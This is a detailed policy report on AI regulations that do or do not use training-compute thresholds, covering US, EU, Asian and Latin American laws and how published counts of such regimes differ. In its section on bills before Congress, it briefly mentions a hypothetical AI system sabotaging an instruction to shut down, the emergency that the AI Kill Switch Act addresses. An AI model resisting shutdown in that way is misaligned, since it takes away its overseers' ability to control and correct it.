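The federal government's current approach to the most advanced models has no compute threshold. Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The order is mostly about cybersecurity, and section 3 sets up voluntary arrangements for "covered frontier models".

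Under the order, several agencies develop a classified benchmarking process to measure how well AI models perform advanced cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, then decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. A developer can ask the government to assess a model that is still in development. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. Under section 3(c), none of this authorises the government to require a licence or approval before release.

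The designation depends on how good a model is at breaking into computer systems, not on its training compute, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could qualify while one trained with 10^27 might not. This avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold, but a developer can't use a classified benchmark to work out whether its model qualifies, and it can't know the result before there is a model to test. Participation is voluntary, so the order doesn't help with developers that decline to take part. It also covers only cyber capabilities, whereas the 2023 order had a separate threshold for biological models.

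### Bills before Congress

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. It came from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that the two released in June and then split into separate bills.

The bill defines a frontier model much as the three state laws do, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations, but it categorizes developers differently. A "large frontier developer" must have had gross revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, with both figures covering the previous three years and including affiliates. A "very large" one must have had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

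These tests would classify some companies differently from California's law, which separates large from smaller frontier developers by annual revenue alone. A laboratory that had earned $60 million in three years and spent $2 billion on AI is a smaller frontier developer in California but would be large under the federal bill. A retailer with annual revenue of $800 million that had trained one model just above 10^26 operations, and spent $200 million on AI altogether, is large in California but would not be large under the bill.

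Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that duties accumulate from one category to the next. Every frontier developer would publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model. Large developers would also publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and pay for an annual audit. Very large ones would also need continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days. Disobeying the order could bring fines of up to $10 million per violation per day.

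Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the 10^26 threshold by regulation but not lower it. The official would have to choose the level that best captures the models presenting catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If Anthropic's account of its 2026 models is right, the official might conclude that 10^26 was already too high but be unable to reduce it.

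Under the bill's text, whether the law applies depends on the number of operations, and the developer's category depends on money. Capability matters later, when the developer assesses the model's risks. Press coverage can give a different impression, as when Saxena (2026) writes in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill would set duties according to what a system can do.

Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). In an emergency, such as an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, the Department of Homeland Security could order a developer to use that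 ability.

The Kill Switch bill measures compute in dollars rather than operations, so it would not create a compute threshold in the strict sense. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, it would generally cover an AI system if developing it took computing power worth more than $100 million at prevailing American cloud prices. Its coverage would therefore shift with the price of computing, as SB 1047's would have. The company would also have to operate the system, offer it to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. This revenue test is narrower than California's, which counts all of a company's revenue.

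Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of "advanced" AI systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the definition as covering any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. By that description, the Act would cover a specialised protein model above the threshold, which the state laws exempt. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, which makes this threshold the hardest of the three to change. A bill attributed to Anthropic would set a lower threshold of 10^25.

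None of these bills has become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a legislative tracking page, shows that the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, with no later step as of September. Obernolte told Saxena that month that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the package could be ready for a floor vote in December. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

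### Attempts to override state AI laws

A federal law could displace the three state thresholds, which is known as pre-emption. Every attempt so far has failed or stalled. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Later that year, supporters of pre-emption failed to get it into the annual defence bill.

Trump then tried to act without Congress, signing an executive order in December 2025 that directed federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to develop a policy withholding certain broadband funds from states with such laws, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and California's SB 53 took effect as planned a few weeks later. By June 2026 the administration's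 effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), and the attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia had objected to it.

The White House also wanted legislation, and in March 2026 it published a blueprint urging Congress to pre-empt state AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome. A bill would need support from Senate Democrats, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have placed a three-year freeze on state laws on how companies build AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. House Democrats rejected it within hours of its release, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*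 (2026).

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, has a narrower clause that would stop states from imposing their own duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Trahan's summary, the clause targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. The bill uses the same 10^26 threshold, so most frontier models under state law would also be frontier models under federal law. States could no longer impose these duties at a lower threshold.

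The November 2026 elections have changed the prospects for that clause by giving Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. Lau and her co-authors reported on 1 December, citing Politico, that Trahan was rewriting the bill to pre-empt only state laws less strict than the federal one, and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. All three state laws stand for now. Under the rewritten bill, a state could probably keep a stricter law, perhaps including one with a lower threshold, but much would depend on how the final text defined "less strict".

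### How 10^26 outlived the federal duty

The 2023 order set 10^26 as a temporary figure until the Commerce Department wrote a definition. Commerce never finished the definition, but other jurisdictions put the figure in their own laws. SB 1047 used it within months of the order and copied the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations". The phrase is still in California's current definition, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, and in the New York and Illinois laws. South Korea chose the same number.

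Under the order, developers whose models passed 10^26 had to give the federal government information about them, including test results that the public might never see. The state laws that now use the same figure mainly require developers to publish documents and report serious incidents to state authorities.

Unlike the order, none of the six regimes requires anyone to report a computing cluster because of its speed, so the federal government no longer gets early notice of where the largest training runs could happen. The order's 10^23 threshold for biological models also has no successor in the laws that regulate developers. The nearest equivalent is the 10^24 figure in the US outbound investment rule, which survived because the Treasury had issued it under a different executive order.

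The outbound investment rule and the European Commission's guidelines currently use the same number as the revoked 10^23 threshold, but neither requires developers to report biological models to the American government.

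## Laws and frameworks that say nothing about compute

Most AI laws and policies assign duties without counting the operations used in training. Some base duties on a system's purpose, others on whether the public can use it, and several on its risk class. The rest either provide for voluntary company reports or leave AI developers under existing law. The current US federal order on frontier models relies on classified tests and also has no compute threshold.

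A law or framework can mention computing without addressing training compute. Chinese and Vietnamese laws refer to computing power (算力 in Chinese, *năng lực tính toán* in Vietnamese) as infrastructure that the state wants to build or share. A text with no FLOP figure can also let the government set one later, as an October 2025 draft of Vietnam's AI law did. A word search can therefore help find relevant passages, but the test is whether any duty or presumption depends on how much computation went into training.

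### China: services offered to the public

The Cyberspace Administration of China (国家互联网信息办公室) and six other government bodies issued *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, the country's interim measures on generative AI, on 10 July 2023, and the measures took effect on 15 August. Under Article 2, they apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in China. They exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering such a service to the domestic public. Because this scope does not depend on training compute, a laboratory could train a model with 10^27 operations for its own research and stay outside the measures, while a start-up that ran a public chatbot on a model trained with 10^23 operations would have to follow them.

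The heaviest duties depend on a service's influence over the public. Under Article 17, providers of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" (具有舆论属性或者社会动员能力) must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. In *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, 解 and 赵 (2023), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, call these procedures the core regulatory requirements for such products. They also report that, two weeks before the measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services. The store told developers that they lacked the licences required in China, citing earlier rules on "deep synthesis", or AI-generated media. Those developers were offering access to someone else's model, so any compute they had used themselves was irrelevant.

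Article 3 of the interim measures calls for "classified and graded" supervision of generative AI services, but it doesn't define the grades. In the English text published by CYRILLA, a database of laws on digital rights, Article 6 promotes "collaborative sharing of computing power resources" so that developers use them more efficiently. The article encourages the use of compute and places no duties on developers for using a lot of it.

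The amended Cybersecurity Law also treats computing power as infrastructure for the state to promote. Legislators adopted the 14-article amendment to the 2016 law in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). The amendment raises fines, extends the law's reach abroad and adds Article 20 on AI, which 金's *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (2026) quotes in full. Under Article 20, the state supports basic research and key technologies such as algorithms, promotes infrastructure including training data and computing power, improves ethical rules, and strengthens risk monitoring and safety supervision. China Daily's *AI support at heart of cybersecurity revision* (2025) gives the same account in English. The parts of the law that bind companies apply to groups such as network service providers and app developers, as CSET's *Cybersecurity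 Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025) explains in the introduction to its translation.

China's third instrument is a guidance document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), a summary by a European standards project in China, reports that the new version classifies risks more finely and introduces principles for grading them by the setting in which people use a system, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. As summarised, the framework grades systems without a compute threshold, although "level of intelligence" may well rise with training compute. The committee was clearly thinking about advanced models. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern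 in the framework about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control over AI.

In March 2024 a group of legal scholars in China published a proposed AI law that would have put "critical AI" under special supervision. This category included foundation models that reached a certain level of compute, parameters or use. The proposal has no legal force, and the official instruments described above contain no explanation for leaving compute out.

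### Vietnam: a threshold in the draft, but not in the law

Vietnam's National Assembly adopted Quốc hội's *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), Law No. 134/2025/QH15, on 10 December 2025. It took effect on 1 March 2026, and the government's news portal has published an English translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Article 9 sorts AI systems into three risk classes:

- A high-risk system could cause significant damage to life, health, legal rights, national or public interests, or national security.
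- A medium-risk system could confuse, influence or manipulate users because they don't realise that they are dealing with AI or with content made by it.
- A low-risk system is any other system.

A system's class depends on its impact on human rights, safety and security; its field of use; and "the scope of users and the scale of influence" (*phạm vi người sử dụng và quy mô ảnh hưởng*). "Scale" here means how many people a system affects, so a small model in a national benefits system could score higher on this criterion than a very large model with a few hundred users.

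Providers classify their own systems before putting them into use. They must notify Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology of any medium- or high-risk system, and may ask the ministry for guidance if they can't tell which class applies. A high-risk system also needs a conformity assessment, which checks it against the law's requirements on risk management, data, technical records and human oversight. An outside body must do this check for some systems. A foreign provider of a high-risk system must have a legal contact point in Vietnam. If the system needs outside certification, the provider must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there.

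Computing appears in several parts of the law, but never in connection with these duties. The state will invest in computing infrastructure, offer shared computing capacity as a public service, and give start-ups vouchers to pay for it. Schools will teach computational thinking. The law also treats general-purpose models as something for the state to fund, particularly large language models in Vietnamese and ethnic minority languages.

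Two months before adoption, the text was quite different. Version 5.0 of the bill, Quốc hội's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), dated 10 October 2025, had a separate section on general-purpose models that closely resembled the EU's rules. Under Article 22, a model had systemic risk if it had high-impact capabilities, if a national AI committee designated it on qualitative criteria, or if its "scale, computing capacity or scope of application" (*quy mô, năng lực tính toán hoặc phạm vi ứng dụng*) exceeded a technical threshold set by the government.

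A provider whose model met the threshold would have had to notify the authorities before putting it on the market. It could have argued that the model posed no systemic risk. Unless that argument succeeded, it would have had to evaluate the model, test it against hostile use, manage systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The authorities could have suspended a model, or banned it from the Vietnamese market if its provider broke these rules. An open-source model would also have lost its exemption from some of the ordinary duties for general-purpose models.

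Even this draft didn't contain a number. The government would have had to choose one and decide what it measured. "Computing capacity" could mean the total computation used in training or the speed of the hardware. The adopted law uses the same Vietnamese words for the shared computing resources that the state provides, which is closer to the second meaning. A comparison that lists Vietnam as having a compute threshold may be relying on this draft, but a FLOP figure for Vietnam would be wrong about both the draft and the adopted law.

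The adopted law omits the draft's section on general-purpose models, including its compute threshold. The law contains no explanation for the change. The National Assembly may have objected to compute as a measure, or it may have dropped the whole section for reasons unrelated to compute.

Vietnam's statute does not mention compute, but the government can still add detail. Article 9 leaves fuller regulation of risk classification to the government, and under Article 13 the Prime Minister draws up the list of high-risk systems. A decree could in principle use technical measures, though it would have to fit the statutory criteria of impact, field and reach, so anyone checking a particular product also needs to read the decrees. The AI chapter of the Digital Technology Industry Law, passed earlier in 2025, can no longer supply a threshold because Article 33 of the new law repeals it.

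### Brazil: risk classes that may move to the regulators

Brazil has a bill but no general AI law. The Senate approved Bill 2338/2023 on 10 December 2024. It sent the text to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025, according to its official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). In the Senate's version, duties depend on a system's level of risk, which is based on an assessment of its impact on human life and fundamental rights (Brasil de Fato, 2024). The high-risk uses include autonomous vehicles, medical diagnosis and recruitment, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Relator do projeto de IA propõe deixar classificação de risco de sistemas* (2026). The bill prohibits some uses, such as autonomous weapons.

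Neither "large-scale" nor "systemic risk" sets a compute threshold in the Senate text. The bill describes a general-purpose system as one built on a model trained on "large-scale" databases, which refers to data, and gives no figure. In the EU, the term "systemic risk" comes with the presumption at 10^25 FLOP. The Brazilian bill uses it for a general-purpose or generative system's significant adverse effects on fundamental rights, and does not presume systemic risk at any amount of compute.

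The Chamber may change how the bill classifies systems. Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy responsible for the bill's text there, said in 2026 that he would remove the passages that classify systems by risk and leave the decision to regulatory agencies. Folha de Pernambuco quotes him as saying that a technology may be high-risk when it first appears but no longer so once people have tested and controlled it. This argument against fixing risk classes in a statute would apply equally to a compute threshold, but Ribeiro was not discussing compute, so his remark does not show that he considered and rejected one.

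On 9 June 2026 Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro's text was not ready and the deputies still had to talk to the Senate, according to TNOnline's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* and Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. Any version that the deputies amend must go back to the Senate for final approval, so Ribeiro wanted to agree the wording with senators first to keep the bill from stalling there. At that point only the Senate had passed a text. If Ribeiro's approach prevails, the statute will specify developers' duties in less detail, and the regulators will have more freedom to choose criteria, possibly including technical ones.

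### Japan and the United Kingdom: few binding duties

Japan's AI Promotion Act became law in 2025 and has applied in full since 1 September of that year. It aims to encourage AI research and use, and it sets up a strategic headquarters led by the Prime Minister. Article 7 applies to businesses that develop or provide products or services using AI-related technology, or that otherwise use it in their work, so it covers both a company that trains a frontier model and a shop that uses a chatbot to answer customers. Their duties are light: they should try to use AI actively and must cooperate with government measures. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and can give guidance, but the Act has no penalties. The Act's mention of computing concerns large-scale facilities that the state should develop and make available for shared use.

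In February 2024, before the Act, a working group of the AI project team in Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party outlined a law under which the government would designate developers of foundation models above a certain scale. The Act contains no such designation. Its general approach is to promote AI and rely on existing laws and guidelines to deal with harm. This explains the Act's light duties, but it is not an official reason for rejecting a compute threshold in particular.

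The United Kingdom has no general AI statute, and by December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill on frontier AI. Existing regulators oversee AI in their own fields. For example, the medicines regulator covers diagnostic software and the Information Commissioner covers personal data. An AI product is therefore regulated when it falls under the ordinary law of its sector. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models by agreement with their developers, who have no statutory duty to submit them.

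Of these five countries, the UK has given the clearest official reason for leaving compute out of its rules. In its March 2023 white paper on AI regulation, the government said that it would regulate uses of AI and would not assign rules or risk levels to whole technologies, because risk depends on context. It thereby deliberately rejected the type of rule that includes compute thresholds. But in its February 2024 response to the consultation on the white paper, the same government suggested training compute and capability tests as possible ways to identify the models that might need binding rules. The Labour government elected that July then promised legislation for "those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models", without saying how it would identify those models. The UK has no rule on compute today mainly because the promised law doesn't exist, and its governments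 have kept the option of a threshold open.

### Other laws, treaties and commitments

The next table covers nine more instruments or national positions. If a country has no general AI law, the table describes the policy document or failed bill that people most often compare with laws elsewhere.

| Jurisdiction or instrument | Text and version | What brings duties or commitments into play | Kind of trigger |
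|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Senate Bill 24-205, as adopted in 2024 | A "high-risk" system that makes, or is a substantial factor in, important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending | Purpose or sector of use |
| Texas | House Bill 149, in force since 1 January 2026 | Developing or deploying AI with a prohibited intent, such as inciting self-harm; some disclosure duties for government agencies | Purpose or sector of use |
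| Council of Europe | Framework Convention on AI, opened for signature in September 2024 | Activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Purpose and context of use; the treaty binds states |
| Taiwan | AI Basic Act, passed in December 2025 | Risk classes that the authorities develop for their own sectors | Risk class |
| Kazakhstan | Law on Artificial Intelligence, signed in November 2025 | A system's degree of risk and degree of autonomy | Risk class |
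| G7 | Hiroshima Process reporting framework, launched in February 2025 | An organisation developing advanced AI decides to submit a report | Voluntary reporting |
| Seoul summit | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | A company signs up; the commitments cover models that match or exceed the most advanced ones | Voluntary commitments |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines, November 2025 | Existing law, with voluntary measures for developers | No duties specific to developing AI models |
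| Canada | No general federal AI law; the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025 | Existing law and a voluntary code for generative AI; the lapsed bill would have covered "high-impact" systems | No duties specific to developing AI models |

Several of these texts use terms that look like references to model size but describe how a system is used or how independently it acts. Canada's lapsed bill used "high-impact" for systems with sensitive uses such as employment decisions, so the term was closer to South Korea's high-impact AI than to the EU's high-impact capabilities. In Kazakhstan, autonomy means how far a system acts without human control, and a simple program can be highly autonomous.

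The Seoul commitments are the most likely to cause confusion because they use the word "thresholds". Each signatory promised to define the level at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and to publish a framework explaining how it would stay below that level. These thresholds are levels of risk, and each company sets its own. A company may use compute within its framework to decide when to run tests. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy, for example, called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that also accounts for better algorithms. Anthropic chose that number and could change it by revising its policy.

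The Seoul commitments define frontier AI by comparison with the most advanced models, much as Article 3(64) of the EU Act defines high-impact capabilities, but they don't add a compute threshold as the Act does. A developer therefore has to compare its model's capabilities with those of other companies' models to decide whether it is covered, and nobody has the authority to correct its answer. The Hiroshima framework doesn't have to settle who is covered, because organisations decide for themselves whether to report.

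The final wording of the laws in the table doesn't by itself show whether legislators considered compute. Colorado's act concerns discrimination in decisions about people, and training compute would be an odd way to find systems that discriminate. The act's trigger suits its purpose, but that doesn't show why the drafters chose it.

### What a large model's developer still has to do

A developer can have substantial duties in a country with no compute threshold. Suppose one company trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations and offers it as a public chatbot. Another company builds a disease-diagnosis tool using a model about the size of Llama 3 8B, which took 7.2 × 10^23 operations to train.

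In the EU and California, the chatbot's model is above the threshold and the diagnostic model is far below it. In Vietnam, the diagnostic tool's provider is likely to have the heavier duties, because health is one of the law's essential fields and a wrong diagnosis could do serious damage. The provider would need a conformity assessment before anyone used the tool. The chatbot would probably be medium-risk if users could mistake it for a person, which would require notifying the ministry and making clear that it is AI. Brazil's Senate text classifies medical diagnosis as a high-risk use, whatever the model's size. In China, both products would come under the generative AI measures if they generated content for the public, but the chatbot is more likely to need a security assessment because it could influence public opinion.

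If the first company had used 2 × 10^24 operations to train a chatbot with the same abilities and users, its legal position in Vietnam and China would be the same. In California, that model would no longer make it a frontier developer. Laws that don't mention compute therefore treat a capable model the same way even if its training compute falls below a threshold used elsewhere. In Vietnam, the 2026 Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP would fall into the same risk class as larger models put to the same use.

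The disadvantage of most of the triggers above is that they depend on a product and its users, whereas a developer can calculate compute before training begins. Vietnam's law applies to research and development in general terms, but providers classify a system only before they put it into use. China's measures exempt models that the domestic public can't use. A company could train a very capable model and run it internally for months without meeting the main trigger in either country. If the model were stolen or caused damage in that time, other laws might apply, but these AI rules would not have required the developer to tell a regulator that the model existed.

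A developer in a country without a compute threshold may still be subject to thresholds elsewhere. A Japanese company that trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP has no duty in Japan that depends on that figure. If it offers the model in the EU, however, it must notify the European Commission, so it has to count its training compute under the EU's rules on what to include.

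## How many regimes there are and why published counts differ

Six binding legal instruments have a compute threshold, and four of those thresholds apply in December 2026. Other reasonable definitions of a regime give totals from one to seven. Most published lists name three or four regimes, but two lists of three may share only the EU.

### The counting rule

An instrument counts as a regime if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

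- Is it binding, meaning that a legislature or agency has adopted it and it is still law?
- Does its figure measure the operations used to train a model, as opposed to the speed of hardware?
- Is the figure in the law itself or in binding secondary rules, and not only in guidance?

The first question, whether a text must be binding, accounts for most of the difference between counts. Any legislator can introduce another bill with a compute figure, so a count that includes proposals has no fixed limit. For example, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs*, mention an Arizona bill, HB 4098, with the same compute, cost and distillation tests as New York's original RAISE Act. Counting only binding texts excludes such bills, as well as California's vetoed SB 1047, the revoked Executive Order 14110, the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule and the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. Six instruments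 remain: the EU AI Act, the California, New York and Illinois laws, South Korea's AI Basic Act and the US outbound investment rule.

All six measure training compute rather than hardware speed, so this distinction removes none of them from the count. It still matters because the 2023 executive order also had a threshold for the speed of computing clusters, and the two kinds of figure are easy to mix up. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from a Washington think tank, describes the training thresholds in state bills as "floating-point operations per second". Taken literally, that would make California's 10^26 a speed one million times the order's cluster threshold.

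Four of the six instruments set their threshold in an act passed by a legislature. South Korea's threshold is in a presidential decree, and the outbound rule is a Treasury regulation. This count includes both because they are binding, but a search limited to statutes would miss them.

The EU's 10^23 FLOP criterion for general-purpose models fails the third question because it appears only in the European Commission's guidelines. Listing the guidelines separately would raise the total to seven but count the EU twice for two steps in applying the same Act.

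### How the total changes

Six regimes have adopted compute thresholds, but only four have thresholds that apply in December 2026. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, so six is the relevant count for a company planning a training run that spring. South Korea's pause on fines and the EU's transition period for older models don't change either count, since the thresholds in both places already apply.

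The outbound investment rule is the most debatable inclusion. It satisfies all three questions, but its duties fall on American investors rather than AI developers. It therefore belongs in a count of laws that use training compute as a legal test, but not in a count of laws that regulate AI developers. Leaving it out gives five adopted laws, three of which apply now.

A much narrower count would include only laws that require developers to report their compute figure. Of the three developer laws that now apply, only the EU's clearly does this, because a provider's notice to the Commission must include the information that shows its model has passed 10^25 FLOP. Reporting is a poor test of whether a regime exists, because it would exclude laws such as California's, which use the compute total only as a trigger.

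The count also depends on the unit used. The six instruments come from six jurisdictions if the American states and the federal government each count as one. Grouping them by country, with the EU as a single unit, leaves three, the EU, South Korea and the United States. Leaving out the outbound rule, New York and Illinois would not change that total. But it can mislead, because it includes the United States, which has no federal law imposing duties on developers above a compute threshold. Counting each of the EU's 27 member states separately gives 29 countries, including the United States, where coverage of developers depends on the state.

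Counts also depend on how "instrument" is defined. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) lists South Korea's Act and its Enforcement Decree as two instruments. This report counts them as one because the Act creates the duty and the decree sets the compute threshold.

| What counts | Adopted | Applying in December 2026 |
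|---|---|---|
| Binding instruments with a training-compute threshold | 6 | 4 |
| The same, with the EU's 10^23 guidelines as a separate entry | 7 | 5 |
| Only instruments that impose duties on AI developers | 5 | 3 |
| Only developer laws with the number in the act itself | 4 | 2 |
| Only developer laws that clearly require the compute figure to reach a regulator | 1 | 1 |
| Countries, with the EU as one | 3 | 3 |

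### Why published lists disagree

*Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026, dated 10 September) has a table of three "existing" regimes. It marks the EU AI Act as in force and Executive Order 14110 as revoked. The third is a UK code of practice for frontier AI, labelled "emerging, non-statutory" and listed without a number. Only the EU AI Act passes the counting rule.

The paper's list is incomplete, and neither its date nor its scope explains the omissions. By September 2026, the California and South Korean thresholds had applied for eight months and the outbound rule for twenty, and New York and Illinois had adopted theirs. The table is also presented as covering existing training-compute regimes in general. The list may have come from the companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which in April already referred to "all three jurisdictions" after discussing the EU Act and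 the revoked American order.

The omissions barely affect Ansari's main argument, which is that training thresholds miss capability gained through extra computation when people use a model, because the missing laws also use training compute. But a reader who took the table as a list of current law would conclude that only one compute threshold was in force anywhere.

A briefing for UK politicians also lists three regimes, but they are the EU, California and New York. It covers enacted laws on extreme dangers from AI, so it includes New York before the duties there begin and leaves out investment rules. It describes amendments to the RAISE Act as still expected, so it was written before the end of March 2026, months before Illinois acted. Its date and scope don't explain why it omits South Korea, whose Act was already law and imposes safety duties on some of the largest systems. The guide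 to frontier AI rules from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, covers the same three jurisdictions. This match is weak evidence that the list is complete, since the research for both may have been limited to Europe and the United States.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment published in February 2026, names the EU, South Korea and California as examples of places with new legal requirements. They happen to be the three jurisdictions where a developer law with a compute threshold now applies, but the report did not choose them for that reason. It describes South Korea's Act by its rules for "high-impact" systems, which have no compute threshold.

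Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath, come closer, discussing four rules with compute thresholds: the EU Act, the outbound rule, and the California and New York laws. They present these as key examples, so omitting South Korea makes the list incomplete but not exactly wrong. Illinois had not yet legislated when they wrote. Their description of New York's law includes the $100 million cost test, which was correct until the amendment of 27 March 2026. The article still gives the right number of operations for New York, but its definition of a frontier model is now out of date.

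Some counts cover a different set of documents. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* has three entries because it covers only California, New York and Illinois. CSIS compares nine frameworks as they stood in June 2026. Six are state bills, including the vetoed SB 1047 and bills still pending in Michigan and Massachusetts. The others are a chapter of the EU's code of practice, the voluntary Seoul commitments and a proposal from Anthropic. This selection makes sense for comparing what lawmakers and companies think developers should do, but only three of the nine are binding laws with a compute threshold.

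The best independent check is a study by Schwab and colleagues of twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China, up to 30 July 2026. They read the original texts of 101 instruments and recorded how each definition of general-purpose AI, or of a related class such as generative AI, determines which models a rule covers. Seventeen jurisdictions had at least one such definition. Fifteen of them relied only on a written description, the type of content a model produces, or both. Only the EU and South Korea used a quantitative threshold, such as training compute or number of parameters, which the paper calls a capability trigger.

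That result agrees with the count of six once the four American instruments are added. The mapping also covered proposals, including bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria, so it suggests that few thresholds are pending in those countries. A seventh regime could still exist, because the twenty jurisdictions leave out Vietnam and Kazakhstan, among others, and the study excluded defence and national security rules, which might include a measure like the American outbound rule.

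### How large is the silent majority?

Six regimes are few compared with the total number of AI laws, but how few depends on what a database counts as an AI law. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, tracks AI-related laws that G20 countries passed between 2016 and 2025. The United States passed the most, with 25, followed by South Korea with 17. The figures for the fourteen countries in the report's chart add up to 96.

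Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026), which republishes the data, explains how the count works. Automated tools search legislative websites for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", and software and people then check the results. Only enacted laws are included, and each counts once, however many AI provisions it has.

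Only one of the six regimes, South Korea's AI Basic Act, is among the 96 laws in the chart, so the share is about 1%, not the roughly 6% that comes from dividing six by 96. The chart has no entry for the EU. It covers national legislation, so it leaves out the three state laws and the outbound rule, which is a regulation. For the same reason, it includes just one law from China, whose government has regulated AI mainly through administrative measures.

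Counts of American state AI laws depend heavily on the definition used. Stanford HAI counts 150 enacted in 2025, including any whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", so Utah's law on mental health chatbots counts as much as California's SB 53. SB 53 and the original RAISE Act, the two laws from that year with a compute threshold, would make up a little over 1% of the total. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) counts only laws that affect private companies developing or using AI, and finds 27 in fourteen states from 2023 to 2025. If both threshold laws are on that list, they make up about 7% of it.

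AGORA, an archive run by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), covers more. According to ETO's *Documentation*, it collects laws, regulations, standards and company documents that directly address AI, and excludes laws of general application, such as civil rights law. It is not limited to law in force, since users can filter entries by enactment status. ETO's *AI innovation and security executive order, Ghana's National AI Strategy, state docs* (2026) reports that the archive had more than 1,000 entries by June 2026. Illinois had not yet enacted its law, so at most five of the six regimes could have been in the archive as binding law, about half of one per cent of its entries.

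ETO had added 67 of those documents in the previous four months. Additions like these lower the percentage even when no country changes its law, so any figure needs the dataset's version and date, such as version 1.30.0 (16 June) of ETO's *AGORA Dataset* (2026). The archive is also a poor basis for a worldwide percentage because it leans heavily towards recent American material, and ETO warns that its few Chinese and British documents can't support broad conclusions about those countries.

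*The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2025) has the broadest geographical coverage, with entries from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. It collects "policies and initiatives", which include strategy documents as well as statutes. National contact points and OECD experts update it, with uneven results. Oxera (2026), an economics consultancy, used the database to map AI policy in the UK and the European Economic Area. Oxera added four policies missing from the database and removed six that had expired in 2025. Few countries on the map had their own AI-specific legislation.

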